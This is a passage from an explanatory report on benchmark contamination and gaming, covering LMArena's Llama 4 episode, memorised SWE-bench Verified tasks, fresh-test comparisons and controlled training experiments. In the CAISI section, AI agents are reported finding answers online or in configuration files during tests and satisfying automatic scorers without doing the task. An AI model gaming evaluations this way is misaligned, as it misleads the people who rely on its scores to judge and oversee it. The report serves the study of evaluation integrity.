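Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks AI models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a question, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site has no fixed answers to memorise, but a developer can still game it by tuning a model to please voters.

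In March 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, first published a policy limiting the public ranking to models that outsiders could use. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, an "experimental" version of its Maverick model ranked second on LMArena. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* recounts that users noticed the version available for public download was different and lacked the ranked version's expressive, emoji-filled replies. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers.

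In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. Neowin reports that LMArena also added the public version to the ranking, where it placed below rivals that were months old.

Meta replied that it experimented with many versions and had labelled this one experimental. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its vice-president for generative AI, publicly denied rumours that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, conceded in a *Financial Times* interview published in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

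LeCun was leaving Meta on poor terms, but his account fits what LMArena had already shown. It does not support the more serious rumour that Meta trained on test sets, since choosing a different version for each benchmark doesn't require training on test questions. Meta admitted using a customised version, but the rumour about test sets remains unproven.

A second dispute concerned versions that never appeared in the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested as many as 27 models on the site in the month before Llama 4's release. It argues that an unstated policy let a few favoured companies test many versions and publish only the best, which biases scores upwards, as picking the best of a thousand models does.

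LMArena rejected the charge of favouritism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It maintained that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It also noted that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, the AI company where several of the study's authors work. Singh and colleagues disclose that Cohere has models on the leaderboard and began private testing to measure the benefit.

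Both sides agree that LMArena did not publish the results of versions that stayed private, but they disagree about whether every company had the same opportunity to test versions privately. Equal access would be fairer, but it would not make the published scores more accurate, because every company could then select the version that scored highest by luck. Singh and colleagues propose that the site publish every result permanently and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time.

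Arena's stricter policy of 30 April 2026 requires a developer to confirm in writing that the version it tests before release is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can evaluate it again. This rule would have caught the experimental Maverick, but a developer could still test 27 versions and release the highest scorer without breaking it.

### SWE-bench Verified, 2026

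Most coding benchmarks use public material, which makes it hard to say what rule a developer would break by training on the answers. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source software projects. A model solves one if its fix passes automated tests that it cannot see. The original fixes are public, and developers routinely train models on open-source code. The benchmark's users expected developers to avoid the answers, but no contract required them to.

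OpenAI, which published this version of the benchmark in 2024, first became suspicious of its own model when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the task description never asked for. The model's written reasoning included that setting and roughly which software version had introduced it, details it could have learned from the release notes.

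OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a wider search for tasks that models remembered. For each task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, the original repair and the tests, and had it question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns to see what they remembered. A separate model graded the replies, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. All three tested models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks.

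The published examples vary in strength. GPT-5.2 reproduced a short repair after seeing a hint that largely implied it, so a good programmer might have guessed the same code. Claude quoted a programmer's comment from the original file word for word, which is much harder to guess. Given a task's identification number, Gemini recalled the description and the repair, including line numbers. These examples are convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the material in training, but they don't show how many of the 500 tasks the models had seen or suggest that any company included the answers on purpose.

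OpenAI also examined the tests themselves. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not reliably solved in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that was not in the description. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

This percentage applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, and would probably be much lower for the rest of the benchmark. It still represents about 82 of the 500 tasks. If all 82 were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

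Faulty tests and contamination are separate problems, but faulty tests increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. When a test requires an arbitrary function name, a model that has memorized the original repair can pass, while a model that writes a different but correct repair fails. Further progress near the top of the ranking may therefore come mainly from memorization. Like the faulty answer key, this is an example of Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal failure, except that a contaminated model has already been trained on the expected answers.

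OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. It also called for strict respect for canary strings. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because contamination there had been rarer and milder. After a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels that benchmark "Flawed".

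### Answers found during the test

A model can also find the answer while taking the test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's AI centre, looked for this in the records of its past evaluations of AI agents, which could run programs and in some cases use the internet. It had allowed internet access on one coding benchmark so that agents could install the software they needed. The test conditions determined what an agent could access, rather than a rule for developers.

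CAISI built a tool to search the records for cheating, and people then checked the successful cases. In a November 2025 post on the results, Hamin and Edelman describe agents that found published solutions to security puzzles online and agents that looked up later versions of the software they were supposed to repair. In another case, agents found an answer that CAISI had accidentally left in a configuration file.

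These discoveries led to successful solutions in 0.3% of runs on the security puzzles and 0.1% on the coding benchmark. A related problem, in which agents satisfied the automatic scorer without doing the intended task, reached 4.8% on a third benchmark. All the figures are lower bounds because the tool may have missed cases.

CAISI distinguishes such discoveries from training data contamination because they can happen even when the questions are newer than the model. A ban on training on test questions would not cover them. Most of the remedies are up to the evaluator. Hamin and Edelman suggest reading the records of each test, closing the loopholes, and stating clearly in the task what an agent may do.

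### What happened to those who broke the rules

The private rules in these cases differ mostly in what a breach costs and in whether anyone outside the company can see it.

| Kind of rule | Example | Consequence of a breach | Who can see a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission limit in a contest | ImageNet's two a week | Results set apart; a request to stay away for 12 months | The organiser, on its own server |
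| Leaderboard policy | Arena's rule that tested and released models must match | Removal until a new evaluation | The organiser and users, by comparing the two versions |
| Written contract or licence | Confidentiality agreements for FrontierMath's mathematicians | A possible claim in court | Often nobody, unless the material appears in public |
| Verbal promise | OpenAI's undertaking not to train on FrontierMath | Mainly loss of trust | The developer |
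| Canary request | BIG-bench's marker | None | The developer, unless its model reveals what it has learned |

The heaviest penalty, Ren Wu's dismissal, came from his employer. Contest organisers and leaderboards can only withhold recognition, which matters mainly to companies that want the publicity. ImageNet could act within days because Baidu could break the rule only by using ImageNet's server. But training takes place on the developer's own computers, and a stronger penalty alone would not have let Epoch AI see what happened there.

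A licence that forbids training on a benchmark would in principle be stronger than a canary string, because the owner could sue. But the owner would need evidence of training on the benchmark, and would have to show that the licence bound a company whose crawler had collected the questions from someone else's website. None of the disputes here led to such a legal claim. A written promise from OpenAI might still have been useful because, as one person in the LessWrong discussion argued, it would have raised OpenAI's legal risk if an employee later revealed a breach.

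### How far the cases generalise

Case reports prove that breaches and accidents happen but not how often, because there is no count of cleanly trained models or of unnoticed breaches. The CAISI figures do have a denominator, but it comes from one evaluator's old records on a few benchmarks.

The cases also come disproportionately from companies that looked for problems and published what they found. OpenAI is involved in four of the cases, and in three it exposed the problem itself. A developer that never checked its training data would have no filtering error to report. Many developers also publish too little for outsiders to check, so the absence of a known case is very weak evidence that a model's scores are clean.

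## Comparing deployed models on old and fresh tests

Outsiders who cannot inspect a developer's training data can still write a new test that matches an old public one, run the same models on both, and compare the scores. A model that did well on the old test partly because it had memorized the questions should do worse on the new one.

By the earlier formula, a model that can solve a share *p* of new questions and has memorised a share *c* of the old test should score *c*(1 − *p*) lower on a fresh test than on the old one. If it can solve 60% of new questions and has memorised 30% of the old ones, its score drops 12 points. If it can solve 95%, the same memorisation lowers its score by only 1.5 points, and memorising the whole test would lower it by only 5. The method therefore works best on weaker models, since a strong model may show almost no gap however many test questions were in its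 training data.

The calculation also assumes that the two tests are equally hard, and most of the disputes about these studies concern that assumption.

### ImageNet rebuilt

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three possible causes of a drop in scores on a new test. Developers may have adapted their models to the old test, in the extreme case by training on its answers; the new questions may be of a harder kind; or the new test may include more hard questions by chance. Chance is easy to rule out with enough questions, since a test of 10,000 photographs has a margin of error of about 1 point. The first two causes are much harder to tell apart.

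The team built new versions of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a test with smaller pictures in ten categories. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr around the same time as the originals. Online workers, following instructions much like the original ones, picked out the photographs that showed the right object. To match the difficulty, the team recorded what share of workers picked each photograph, and chose new photographs so that these shares were spread the same way as in the original test.

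Every model did worse on the new tests, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%. But the order of the models hardly changed, and the better models lost slightly less than the weaker ones. If years of tuning against the same test had caused the drop, the later models should have lost the most, because their developers had the most chances to adapt them to it. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably harder. They also made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. The versions differed only in how often workers had picked the photographs, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points between them, and on the easiest version the models beat their original scores.

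The comparison cannot rule out overfitting that raised all the old scores by the same amount, because the models' order would have stayed the same in that case too.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced most of the drop to the matching step. Only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so the share who picked it was a noisy measure of how clear it was. The Flickr pool contained many unclear photographs, whereas ImageNet's creators had already filtered theirs. A Flickr photograph that seven out of ten workers picked was therefore fairly likely to be an unclear one that had scored well by chance, just as the top score among a thousand models is usually due partly to chance.

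Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each photograph again. They picked the original photographs 85% of the time and the new ones 81%, although the new ones had scored slightly higher in the first measurements. Correcting for this error left only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point average drop unexplained.

More workers would have reduced the problem only gradually. In the paper's simplified, illustrative model, with *n* workers per photograph, a share 4/(*n* + 4) of the new test is no clearer than the unfiltered pool. That share is 29% with ten workers and 9% with 40. A regulator who treated the whole 11.7-point drop as evidence of overfitting would have been wrong about more than two-thirds of it, even though Recht and colleagues matched the tests with unusual care.

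### Kaggle's random split

An organiser can avoid the matching problem by writing one large test and dividing it at random. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, does this. Contestants see their score on the public part after each submission and their score on the private part only when the contest ends. *The Ladder* (2015), a paper on how to run contest rankings, noted many complaints on Kaggle's forums that contestants were overfitting to the public part.

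*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores across 120 contests. It looked most closely at 34 that ranked contestants by accuracy and had at least 1,000 submissions each. In 33 of these, private scores rose in step with public ones. The organisers of the other contest confirmed that they had not split the test properly at random.

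Contestants near the top of the ranking had the most to gain from overfitting, so the team examined the top tenth of submissions separately. The effect there was typically less than 1 percentage point. Two more contests had larger gaps, but one had a public test of only 90 items, and the other took all its data from seven people. Gaps too large to be explained by chance were still more common than expected, especially among the top submissions, so a small amount of overfitting probably took place.

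*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of Kaggle contests, similarly reports that public and private scores generally move in parallel, though both can vary considerably and some contests have large gaps between the two.

These results are good evidence that ordinary repeated testing does little damage on a large test. They are much less informative about memorisation, because Kaggle kept the answers secret and contestants could adapt only to their scores. Small effects still matter near a pass mark such as China's, where one extra point can decide whether a model passes.

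### GSM1k and the differences between model families

Language models may have trained on the answers to a test. Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale, the company behind the DualChem benchmark, tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They used GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that imitate GSM8K. People wrote all the problems without help from a language model, and the team matched the two tests on the number of steps per problem and the size of the answers.

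They then checked in three ways whether the new test was as hard as GSM8K. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Other people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes, so the new test may be slightly easier. Two models whose training data predated GSM8K scored about the same on both tests. This last check is probably the weakest, because models that old can solve few problems on either test.

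The worst models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k. Each test has around 1,200 questions, so for a model that gets 80% right, the standard error of the difference between its two scores is roughly 1.6 points. Chance can explain a gap of 2 points but is unlikely to explain one of 8. Patterns across related models are more convincing than single results. Nearly every version of Phi and Mistral did worse on the new problems, whereas Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no gap. Several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did much worse on GSM1k, as Goodhart's law would predict where developers compete for rank.

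The models with large gaps could still do arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the leading models had such small gaps. The developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been able to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. The team thinks the second is more likely, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for just one model. The formula also supports this explanation, since a model that solves 95% of new problems can gain little from memorizing old ones.

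To see whether memorisation explained the gaps, the team measured how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8K's test questions. Models that were more likely to do so tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36. Some models did not fit the pattern at all:

| Model | Signs of having seen GSM8K | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llemma | Strong; its developers found a few of the questions in its training data | Minimal |
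| Math-Shepherd | Fairly weak | Among the largest |
| Mixtral-8x22b and its instruction-trained version | The weakest and the strongest of all the models | Similar for both |

Math-Shepherd learned from synthetic data with a grade for each step of a solution. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it learned the correct chains of reasoning for GSM8K from this data without being trained on the questions themselves. They add that developers may have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or chosen the final version of a model by its benchmark score.

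Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first but committed to publishing it by June 2025. A fresh test loses its value for this purpose once later models can train on it.

### When fresh questions do not help

A fresh test of the same kind cannot reveal training on the test task, because that training raises scores on both the old test and the fresh one. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on part of GSM8K's published training set, and GPT models still did about as well on the fresh test, GSM1k, as on GSM8K. Comparing scores on the two tests can detect an 8-point gap from memorised questions, but it might miss all of the advantage that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues attributed to training on the test task.

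Arena is an extreme case because its visitors type new questions every day. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data and scored it on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from the same kind of questions. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model could improve without training on the test questions because Arena's users tend to ask for similar things and like similar answers.

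Singh and colleagues also estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%. LMArena replied that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, which addresses fairness between companies more than the effect of the data on scores. The experiment is limited because it used ArenaHard rather than the live ranking, and it does not show that any company trained on Arena data in this way. The work also came partly from a competitor on the site.

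Fresh questions could also help with the separate problem of private testing. A second round of voting should remove some of the luck from the score of the best of 27 versions, whether or not the company trained on Arena data.

### Qwen and the unfinished questions

Matched tests take a lot of work to write, so some researchers compare an old benchmark with a similar newer one and look for direct signs of memorization. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* after other groups reported a strange result for Qwen2.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reinforcement learning improved its scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, even when the training rewarded answers at random. The same method did little for Meta's Llama.

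Wu and colleagues gave each model only the first 60% of a problem and let it continue. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly 54.6% of the time and gave the correct answer 53.6% of the time. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release, the Qwen model reproduced none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

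Some endings are easy to guess, so Qwen's results need to be compared with Llama's. Given 80% of the text of problems from AIME 2025, a recent mathematics contest, Qwen completed 5 of 30 exactly and Llama completed 3. Guessing cannot explain the 50-point difference between the two models on MATH-500. The test's age alone does not explain it either, because Qwen completed hardly any of the problems in Minerva Math, an older public test.

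The team then generated arithmetic problems at random, so that no model could have seen them. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems. Random rewards apparently helped on MATH-500 because they made the model more likely to produce answers it had memorized. Arithmetic is quite different from competition mathematics, so the two tests are not a matched comparison, and the completion test is stronger evidence that the model had seen MATH-500.

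But it doesn't measure how far the score was inflated. A model may have memorized a question it could have solved anyway, or memorized the question but not the answer. Wu and colleagues describe the contamination as inadvertent and note that such problems are hard to remove from huge collections of web pages.

### Questions newer than the model

Every model has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Questions published later are fresh for that model, so nobody has to write a special test. An evaluator can compare the model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff, using a benchmark with dated questions such as LiveCodeBench, which collects problems from programming contests. A sudden drop at the cutoff suggests that the model had seen some of the earlier problems or their solutions.

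Comparing scores from before and after a model's training cutoff assumes that the problems stayed equally difficult. If contests happened to get harder just after the cutoff, an uncontaminated model's score would drop too. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes a good check, which is to look for a drop at each model's own cutoff and at the other models' cutoffs. On 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each dropped at their own cutoff, and chance alone would produce drops at least that large only 2.3% and 1.7% of the time, respectively. Neither dropped significantly at the other cutoffs. A batch of hard problems should have lowered several models' scores at once, so memory is the better explanation. The paper cautions that detecting a leak this way does not measure how much it raised the score.

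Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) object in *Test of Time* that the result depends heavily on how the questions are written. They collected mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period and had a language model turn theorems from them into 1,643 multi-step problems. Eight models showed no overall drop after their cutoffs. They scored 2.2 points higher on average on problems from the later papers, possibly because those papers led to easier questions.

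When the team made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of the same papers, the effect changed direction. Scores after the cutoff were lower by 0.7 to 2.3 points for three of the eight models, and by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three older models on a related set of papers.

The clear drop for GPT-4 and GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench also disappeared when a language model reworded 400 of its problems so that the same program would still solve them. On multiple-choice questions about news events, rewording only reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop, from 7.6 points to 5.0.

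Another experiment used Olmo 2, whose training data are public. The team chose 40 papers known to be in those data and estimated which training documents had most influenced the model's response to each question. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the generated problems. The sample is small, but the result supports the paper's warning that a model may have trained on the documents behind a test even if its scores show no drop.

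This objection mostly weakens claims that a model is clean, and does much less to weaken evidence from a drop in scores that someone has found. If a model loses its advantage when a problem is reworded, it may well have been relying on the original wording, as it would if it had memorised the problem. And if training on a paper didn't help a model answer hard questions about it, a regulator has little reason to worry about those scores, though Angulo and colleagues would still want to know that the source had leaked.

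*InteractBench* (2026), a competitive programming benchmark, compares scores by problem release date for more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It averages scores on all problems released after a dividing date, and shifts that date a year at a time. The averages changed gradually, with no sudden drop. This is mildly reassuring, but yearly steps could easily blur a drop at a training cutoff in the middle of a year, and each average combines all the later years.

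### Pervasive contamination and stable rankings

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, argue that contamination is pervasive. They tested six models, from GPT-4o to Qwen3-235B, on questions from MMLU. They searched the web for a sample of 513 questions and found 13.8% online with their answers. The models' average accuracy fell by 7 points when questions were reworded to refer to their main subject indirectly. The models also filled in hidden parts of questions or answer options so often that Reddy and Karmakar flagged 72.5% of cases as memorised.

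The evidence is weaker than it appears from these figures. The second test used only 100 questions, about 17 per subject, and GPT-4o wrote the new versions, which may have been harder or less clear. GPT-4o scored 9 points higher on paraphrased questions than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, barely above guessing, more likely because of a scoring fault than a lack of ability. A good reader can often supply a missing word from context, so some of what the third test treats as memory is probably ordinary language skill. The paper's estimate that contamination raised scores by 3 to 5 points is accuracy multiplied by the share of questions found online and by a fixed factor of 0.4, and nobody measured the gain on fresh questions.

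Still, the Qwen results and OpenAI's own disclosures make it hard to dispute that many models have seen many public test questions. It is more useful to ask how much this changes the scores.

Rankings probably survive on a fresh test when models' scores are far apart or the models come from the same developer. They are least reliable when models from different families have close scores. In ImageNet and Kaggle, the order of entries held up despite years of repeated testing, partly because the models trained on separate, labelled data and no contestant had the test answers. The order also held because the models all lost similar amounts on the new ImageNet test. Language models lose differing amounts, so a Phi model that leads a Claude model by 5 points on GSM8K could easily fall behind it on GSM1k.

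A regulator that sets a pass mark needs stable scores as well as a stable ranking. With a pass mark of 80%, the best ImageNet model would have passed on the old test and failed by 8 points on the new one, even though it still ranked near the top and its score fell mostly because the new photographs were harder.

### What a gap can prove

An evaluator has to rule out causes unrelated to the training data before treating a gap as evidence of inflated scores. Further testing can detect some of these causes.

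| Possible cause of a lower score on the fresh test | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|
| The new questions are harder | Models that cannot have seen the old test also score lower |
| The developer or evaluator selected the model for a lucky high score | The drop is about as large on new questions as the number of attempts would predict |
| The developer repeatedly adjusted the model to its test score | Records of submissions or internal test runs |
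| The model trained on the test questions | It can complete the old questions but not comparable new ones; copies turn up in the training data |

Even the results in the last row could be accidental or deliberate, because a web crawler that collected MATH-500 and an engineer who added it on purpose could produce the same scores and the same completed questions. A gap on a well-matched test can show at most that the old score overstates what the model can do on new questions, not who put the old ones into the training data or whether anyone knew.

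A regulator may not need to know this to refuse approval. It can disregard the old score and apply the pass mark to the fresh one, provided it has checked the difficulty of the new questions and allowed for chance. To fine a developer for deliberately training on the test, the regulator would need evidence about the training itself, such as internal messages or records of how the developer assembled the data.

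## Experiments that train models on test questions

When a deployed model scores lower on a fresh test, the reason may be memorised answers, harder questions or luck. To separate these causes, researchers train two otherwise identical models, one with the test questions in its data and one without, and give both the same test. Any difference beyond chance comes from training on the questions. The researchers can also vary how many copies of the questions the data contains, how they are worded and when in training they appear, to see which of these affects the score.

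In 2022, Inbal Magar and Roy Schwartz trained small language models, with 110 million and 345 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on test questions. They distinguished memorising a test example, which means storing it, from exploiting it, which means using it to score higher. A model can memorise an example without exploiting it. According to a summary in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026), exploitation increased with model size and with the number of copies of the test examples in the training data.

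In 2023 Shuo Yang and colleagues fine-tuned finished models on reworded benchmark questions. One model, with 13 billion parameters, then scored comparably to GPT-4 on the same benchmarks. The models had no later training that could have weakened the effect of those questions.

### The same fact, seen and unseen

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026; not the Singh of the Arena study) provides the most tightly controlled comparison so far. It uses 2,048 small programming tasks, each with an arbitrary key and four possible values. Only one value is right, and nothing in the task reveals which, so a model that has not seen the answer can only guess.

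Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks. Every task therefore has one result from a model trained on its answer and one from a model trained equally but without that answer, so a difference between the two can't be due to the exposed tasks being easier. The models were Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, and the tasks used Python or the database language SQL.

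Without exposure to the test questions, the models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing. Exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and each of the four results is very unlikely to be due to chance.

These gains are small given that each answer appeared 64 times in training. By the earlier formula for memorised answers, the models recalled only about 4% to 14% of the answers. Singh also applied the adapters at 28% to 44% of full strength, which probably reduced the gains. The larger model gained more on SQL and less on Python, but adapter strength and the randomness of the output also varied between tests, so the effect of model size is unclear. The experiment is good evidence that exposure raises scores, but only weak evidence of how much it usually raises them.

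### Copies, model size and other data

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, tested the effects of model size, repetition and the amount of training data separately. They mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the pretraining data. Some questions appeared 4 times, some 12 and some up to 144. They held out another 10,000 questions and removed near-duplicates, so that training on one question would not give away another.

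The models in this table all trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for the amount of training data, named after a model called Chinchilla.

| Parameters | Score on unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

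A weak model can score above 95% if its training data repeats the test questions often enough. Including four copies of the questions raised the smallest model's score by about 6 points and the two largest models' scores by about 15.

The larger models in the table also had more data, so Bordt and colleagues ran two further tests that varied model size and data separately. When every model trained on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies added 5 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. The effect shrank when the smallest model trained on more data. Twelve copies added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount and had no detectable effect at 15 times that amount.

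The effect shrinks as the model trains on other data, which is known as forgetting. In another run, Bordt and colleagues put all the test questions into one early stretch of training and continued with clean data. After one further Chinchilla amount of data, the model still did better on the questions it had trained on. After five, it no longer did, even on questions repeated 144 times. The team then trained a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on four copies of several benchmarks, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain, leaving about 2 points.

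In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues added translation test questions to the pretraining data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They also used a test from the following year, which the models had not been trained on, to check whether the models had simply become better translators. Their main measure was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation.

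When the training data contained both the original sentence and its translation, scores rose by up to 9 BLEU points for the smaller model and 30 for the larger. Gains were up to 26 points larger on the contaminated test than on the clean one, so most of the improvement did not reflect better translation. The effect faded with further training, but much of it remained. In one case with 100 copies, scores jumped by about 70 points and were still about 40 points higher after roughly 100,000 more training steps.

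The two studies are easier to reconcile when training data is measured relative to model size. Kocyigit and colleagues gave both models the same 325 billion tokens, about 16 times the Chinchilla amount for the small model but only twice that for the large one. Even when the test questions came early, the large model had only about 1.4 Chinchilla amounts of training left in which to forget them. Bordt and colleagues also found that test questions still gave a clear advantage after one such amount of further training. The difference between the two translation models therefore reflects both the large model's greater capacity to memorise and its having less time to forget, relative to its size.

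*The Contamination Paradox*, a 2025 workshop paper, attributes memorisation to a model's capacity and to how much memorising the test reduces the model's training error. That reduction depends on the test's share of the training data, and ten copies of a test make up a much larger share of a small dataset than of a large one. On this account, model size, repetition and data volume all matter, and no single one explains the disagreement.

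The timing of the copies also affects the score. Kocyigit and colleagues found that copies spread evenly through training inflated the final score more than copies concentrated at any one point, even late. Bordt and colleagues likewise saw the strongest effect for questions that kept recurring. These findings make accidental contamination more worrying, because developers usually shuffle their data, so a benchmark posted on many websites will turn up throughout training. The 144 copies were completely forgotten only when they came early and then stopped.

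### Longer answers need more copies

Most of these tests were multiple choice, but Schaeffer and colleagues used MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems that require a written solution. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test. Models trained on up to ten copies scored about as badly as models that had not been trained on the test. At around 100 copies, scores jumped almost to the maximum.

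The share of test questions in the training data cannot alone explain why four copies raised scores in Bordt and colleagues' experiment while ten copies of MATH had little effect. By a rough calculation, the ten copies of MATH were about 0.2% of the largest model's training data. Four copies of 10,000 multiple-choice questions were only about 0.013% of the training data for Bordt and colleagues' 774-million-parameter model, yet they raised its score by about 15 points. The answer format is a more likely reason. Weak memorization can be enough to change which of four options a model picks, but to recite a solution the model has to get hundreds of tokens right in a row.

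Randomness in how a model picks each token also disrupts recitation. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models and cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. The effect was larger for long memorised solutions than for short ones. An evaluator could use this by requiring full solutions and sampling them with some randomness, though the results come from models that could do almost no mathematics by themselves.

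Schaeffer and colleagues also report that training on a single copy of the test let most models predict the text of its solutions better than unlimited clean training would have, if one extrapolates the usual trends. However, the single copy had almost no effect on the number of problems the models solved.

### When rewording removes the advantage

The experiments' results differ most on whether training on test questions still helps once the wording changes. When Schaeffer and colleagues rephrased the MATH problems or changed their numbers, every model they tested scored about zero, however many copies were in its training data. But in LeakScale, exposure still added 3.2 to 10.3 points on paraphrased tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh also renamed the tables and fields. Spiesberger and colleagues found gains even on questions they had left out of the training data.

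These results are probably compatible, because the models differed in what they could learn. Singh's reworded tasks kept the same key, which was all a model needed to recall the answer. Without contamination, Schaeffer and colleagues' models solved at most 0.04% of the rephrased problems, so they had almost no skill to build on and could only recite. The Olmo 3 model that Spiesberger and colleagues trained could already answer 66% of MuSR's reasoning questions correctly, and it learned from worked solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so it could pick up a method as well as answers.

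What the model learned varied between benchmarks. On MuSR, training on reworded questions helped about as much as training on exact copies. On MBPP, a Python benchmark, exact copies added 17 points on the questions that were copied and 2 on the rest. Reworded copies added 9 points on the questions that were copied and 7 on the rest, and raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55% to 67%. These gains look more like learning to program than gaming the benchmark. On ZebraLogic, reworded copies hardly helped, and training on one heavily altered set of puzzles lowered the score by more than 8 points.

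Spiesberger and colleagues also tried to estimate the effect of a realistic amount of contamination. They wrote four reworded versions of each of 125 MuSR questions and mixed the resulting 500 into 10,000 ordinary training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models from the Olmo and Qwen families scored 10 to 11 points higher than uncontaminated versions on the MuSR questions left out of training.

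The dose of duplicates may be unrealistically high. The researchers based it on how often they found duplicates of MBPP questions, many of which are common programming exercises, and they found no MuSR duplicates in the Olmo data they searched. For Olmo, part of the 11-point gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57% to 51%. The estimate has also varied between versions of the study, and *soft contamination*, a summary on co-author Gavin Leech's website, gives 13 to 19 points.

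*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) measured memorisation as the gap between a model's scores on original questions and its scores on paraphrases of them. Training on the test set widened this gap by 18.7 percentage points, while training on the benchmark's official practice questions produced no gap. The practice questions could still have raised scores, because a model that gets better at the task in general improves on the originals and the paraphrases alike, which leaves the gap unchanged.

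### Giving every model the same practice

Practice on the task is what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues set out to measure. They assumed that a model's accuracy rises with the logarithm of the computation used to pretrain it, and fitted this equation to their 56 models:

*A* = *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*.

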